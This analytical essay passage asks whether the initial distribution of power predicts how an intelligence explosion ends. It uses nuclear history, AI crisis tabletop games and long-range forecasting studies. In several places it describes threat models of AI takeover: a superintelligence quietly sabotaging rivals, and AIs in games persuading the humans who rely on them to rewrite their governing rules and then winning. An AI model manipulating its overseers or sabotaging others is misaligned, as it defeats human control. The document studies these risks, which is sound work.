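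The United States could keep its atomic monopoly only by stopping every capable rival from repeating what American engineers had done, so the monopoly weakened with time. A country with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council can keep it by refusing to change the rules, so delay protects the seat. The seats also served five governments instead of one, which gave the strongest countries of 1945 a shared reason to defend them. The Baruch Plan might have turned the American lead into a similarly durable institution, but by then the Soviet Union already had a veto and would not give it up.

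A lasting privilege can still have little effect on the long-run outcome. France's veto lets it block UN Security Council resolutions, but not decide how the world uses its resources. A permanent seat can also outlast the aims of the government that first held it. China's Nationalist government received its seat in 1945, and in 1971 the UN gave it to the communists who had driven the Nationalists from the mainland. Someone in 1945 could have correctly predicted that China would still have a veto today and easily been wrong about how China would use it.

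A lead in AI might disappear faster than the atomic monopoly did. Soviet engineers had Fuchs's description of the bomb in 1945 but still spent four years building reactors and factories to make the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished software and needs only enough chips to run it.

In other ways, an AI lead could be much more powerful. The United States took years to build 50 bombs, while the owner of a superintelligence could run as many copies as its chips allowed on the first day. Unlike an atomic bomb, a superintelligence might also design better versions of itself and quietly sabotage rivals' AI projects. Alexander suggests that it might bring about regime change without bloodshed, which would weaken the moral objection that helped restrain Truman. An AI with control of the world's robots could also enforce a constitution itself, whereas the UN has no army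 to enforce its Charter against a powerful country.

The distribution of power in 1945 was a useful guide to the future, even though the United States failed to dominate the Soviet Union. The two countries were the strongest at the end of the war and were still the strongest 40 years later. But an observer in 1945 would have been wrong to conclude that the United States would soon rule the Soviet Union because it alone had atomic bombs.

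### What happens when people play out the crisis

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version after 30 events, when the designers were still changing the rules. In 2024 the facilitators drew lessons from 43 games they had run over four years, with almost 200 hours of play. Players repeatedly made international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could dramatically change a game.

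If a surprise in the middle of a game can change its course, the opening position hasn't settled the ending. But facilitators can introduce such surprises to make a game more interesting or instructive. The rules and players also varied across the 43 games, so the games weren't repetitions of one experiment. The facilitators based their lessons on patterns they noticed, not on a count of how often a fixed start led to each ending.

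The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027* and has run more since. Players represent the US and Chinese governments, AI companies, Europe and AI safety researchers, and one person plays the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in one session. He explains in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that each 30-minute round represents a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable. The AI player determines the AI's goals randomly, and they can be aligned, misaligned or a mixture of the two.

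Games with the same distribution of human power can therefore end differently because of a dice roll. Rolling dice is a reasonable way to represent uncertainty about alignment, but it makes the games harder to use as a test of the 2021 claim, which assumes an aligned AI. To test it, organizers would have to separate the sessions in which the AI followed its controller's instructions from the rest.

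Two more recent sessions had opposite outcomes, according to someone who played in both. In one, the US government was much more competent, and more worried about AI, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the competent and worried one, and it would accept neither an AI takeover nor American dominance. The other players behaved much as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

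These results suggest that a cautious government needs power as well as good intentions. In the first game, China proposed an alternative to the American deal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid of opposing the United States. In the second, China could not offer enough to an American government and a leading company that expected to win the race and didn't care much about the risk of an AI takeover. Both games fit the 2021 claim well, since the distribution of power and the ideas of the people who held it both seem to have affected the result.

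Two games are very little evidence, though. If the start had no effect and each game were a coin toss between humans and AIs, two games would have different winners half the time. Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more aggressively, so bolder players might have changed the second ending. The game also began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to negotiate.

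Power shifted during the China game too. One company's AIs began as about 20% of the total AI population and at one point made up slightly more than half. Missile strikes then destroyed data centres, which made Taiwan's monthly output of new chips a larger share of the world's remaining computing power. During a power struggle inside an American company, it became important who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. Someone who had counted only each side's chips before the first round would have missed much of this.

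Persuasion by AI also helped decide the result. Everyone who mattered came to depend on AI advisers, so an AI could persuade people to rewrite the rules it was supposed to follow. The player who described the sessions wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive. If a facilitator overestimates how strong or lasting persuasion is, the AI will win too often from almost any starting position.

People with little power at the start of a game may find it hard to gain more. At an exercise in Warsaw in September 2025, 19 leaders of animal protection groups played out the arrival of advanced AI. Moves by the great powers and disruptions to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts to help animals, and mass campaigns struggled against political crackdowns. This was a single exercise, and the designers of such games decide how much a protest can achieve. Campaigners in a real crisis might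 find allies the designers hadn't thought of.

The policy research organization RAND has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. The ones it has repeated are the most useful here. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, and RAND has published results from four runs of another. In both, participants play the president's most senior security advisers during an acute crisis. Their staffs present possible responses, someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group recommends what the president should do.

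Repeated runs can show whether people in the same roles, with the same information, make the same choice. If each group were equally likely to recommend either of two responses, all six would agree only about 3% of the time. Agreement would therefore suggest that something besides chance influenced the groups, though it could be the way the staff presented the options. The game also ends with a recommendation, so it doesn't show whether the president would reject it or whether a rival would respond in a way the players didn't expect.

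| Exercise | Sessions | Roles | Opening situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 in the 2024 review | United States, China and AI developers | A race to build more powerful AI |
| AI Futures Project | About 25 before April 2025, and more since | Governments, AI companies, safety researchers and the AI | Varies; about nine months before superintelligence in the China game |
| RAND's Two Moonshots | 6 | Senior US security advisers | An acute national security or economic crisis |
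| RAND's other repeated scenario | 4 | Senior US security advisers | An acute national security or economic crisis |

Facilitators can strongly influence any of these games. In Millennium Challenge, a US military exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet with a surprise attack. The organizers still wanted to test equipment and procedures, so they refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. The American side then won, but that result mostly reflected the organizers' decision to intervene.

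The choice of players also matters. People who give up a day to simulate an AI crisis probably know more about AI risk than the average minister, and may be keener to strike a deal. They also don't lose an election or go to prison if their plan fails. Adler points out that a real superintelligence could probably think of better plans than he did when playing the AI.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* cites research on business, medicine, politics and education to support role-playing as a forecasting method. Researchers in those fields can sometimes compare what players did with what real people did later, but no such comparison is possible yet for superintelligence.

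Organizers could still learn more from the games by treating them as experiments. Suppose they ran two opening positions 20 times each, with new players and facilitators every time, and asked everyone for a forecast before the first move. If 16 games from one position ended well and only four from the other, the starting position would explain 36% of the variance in outcomes. That is too little to count as "mostly determined" on the scale used earlier, though most people would say that the start mattered enormously.

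### How well experts foresee political change

A prediction made at the start of an intelligence explosion about how it will end is a political forecast, and the record of long-range forecasts is poorly documented. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that the grant-maker commissioned a study of them, but that its results were difficult to learn from. Forecasts are often worded too vaguely for anyone to say later whether they were right.

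*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) tested forecasts on unusually clear questions. In 1988, the researchers asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997, they put similar questions to 34 people, and also asked 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. By 2022, they could score all the answers.

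They used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Tetlock and colleagues also measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. Dividing that measure by the original variance gives the share of variance resolved.

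| Forecasts | Brier score at 5 years | At 10 years | At 25 years | Share of variance resolved, all periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, by specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 59% |
| New nuclear powers, by others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 30% |
| Border changes, by specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 26% |
| Border changes, by others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 30% |

The nuclear specialists forecast well, despite spending only about a minute on each country. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to test a weapon within 25 years, and 9% to those that did not. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) adds that, whatever their threshold for acting, decision-makers should have preferred the specialists' nuclear forecasts to other people's. Expertise made no clear difference to forecasts about borders.

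On this evidence, observers can sometimes predict more than half the variance in a political outcome decades ahead. But only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period, so the 59% depends on very few events. Much of the 59% also comes from knowing that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to become one. At five years, only one of the 42 questions involved such an event, so always predicting no change would have matched the specialists' score of 0.02.

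Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They describe the years they covered as a placid period. They asked about borders only in 1997, so the study didn't test whether anyone in 1988 would have foreseen the breakup of the Soviet Union. An intelligence explosion would be much harder to forecast than the subjects they picked.

A single event can also reverse the ranking of forecasters. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out in those ten years, the specialists' average error on the ten- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others. Experts with an excellent record in ordinary times could likewise be the most wrong about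 an unprecedented event.

These findings apply only loosely to a forecast made a few months before superintelligence. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, which suggests that forecasters would do better over months than over decades, but the shortest period in the study was five years. In Tetlock's earlier research on forecasts of one to five years, experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation when predicting changes of leader and policy, and the course of an intelligence explosion could depend heavily on both.

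A few months might also contain far more change than usual. At ten times the normal pace of technological progress, six months would produce roughly five years' worth of new technology. A forecaster could still rely on facts that follow the ordinary calendar, such as the date of the next election, but other facts, such as which side had the better weapons, might change several times before the forecast came due. If the crucial facts were secret, an observer could be as wrong as the CIA was in July 1949, less than two months before the first Soviet nuclear test.
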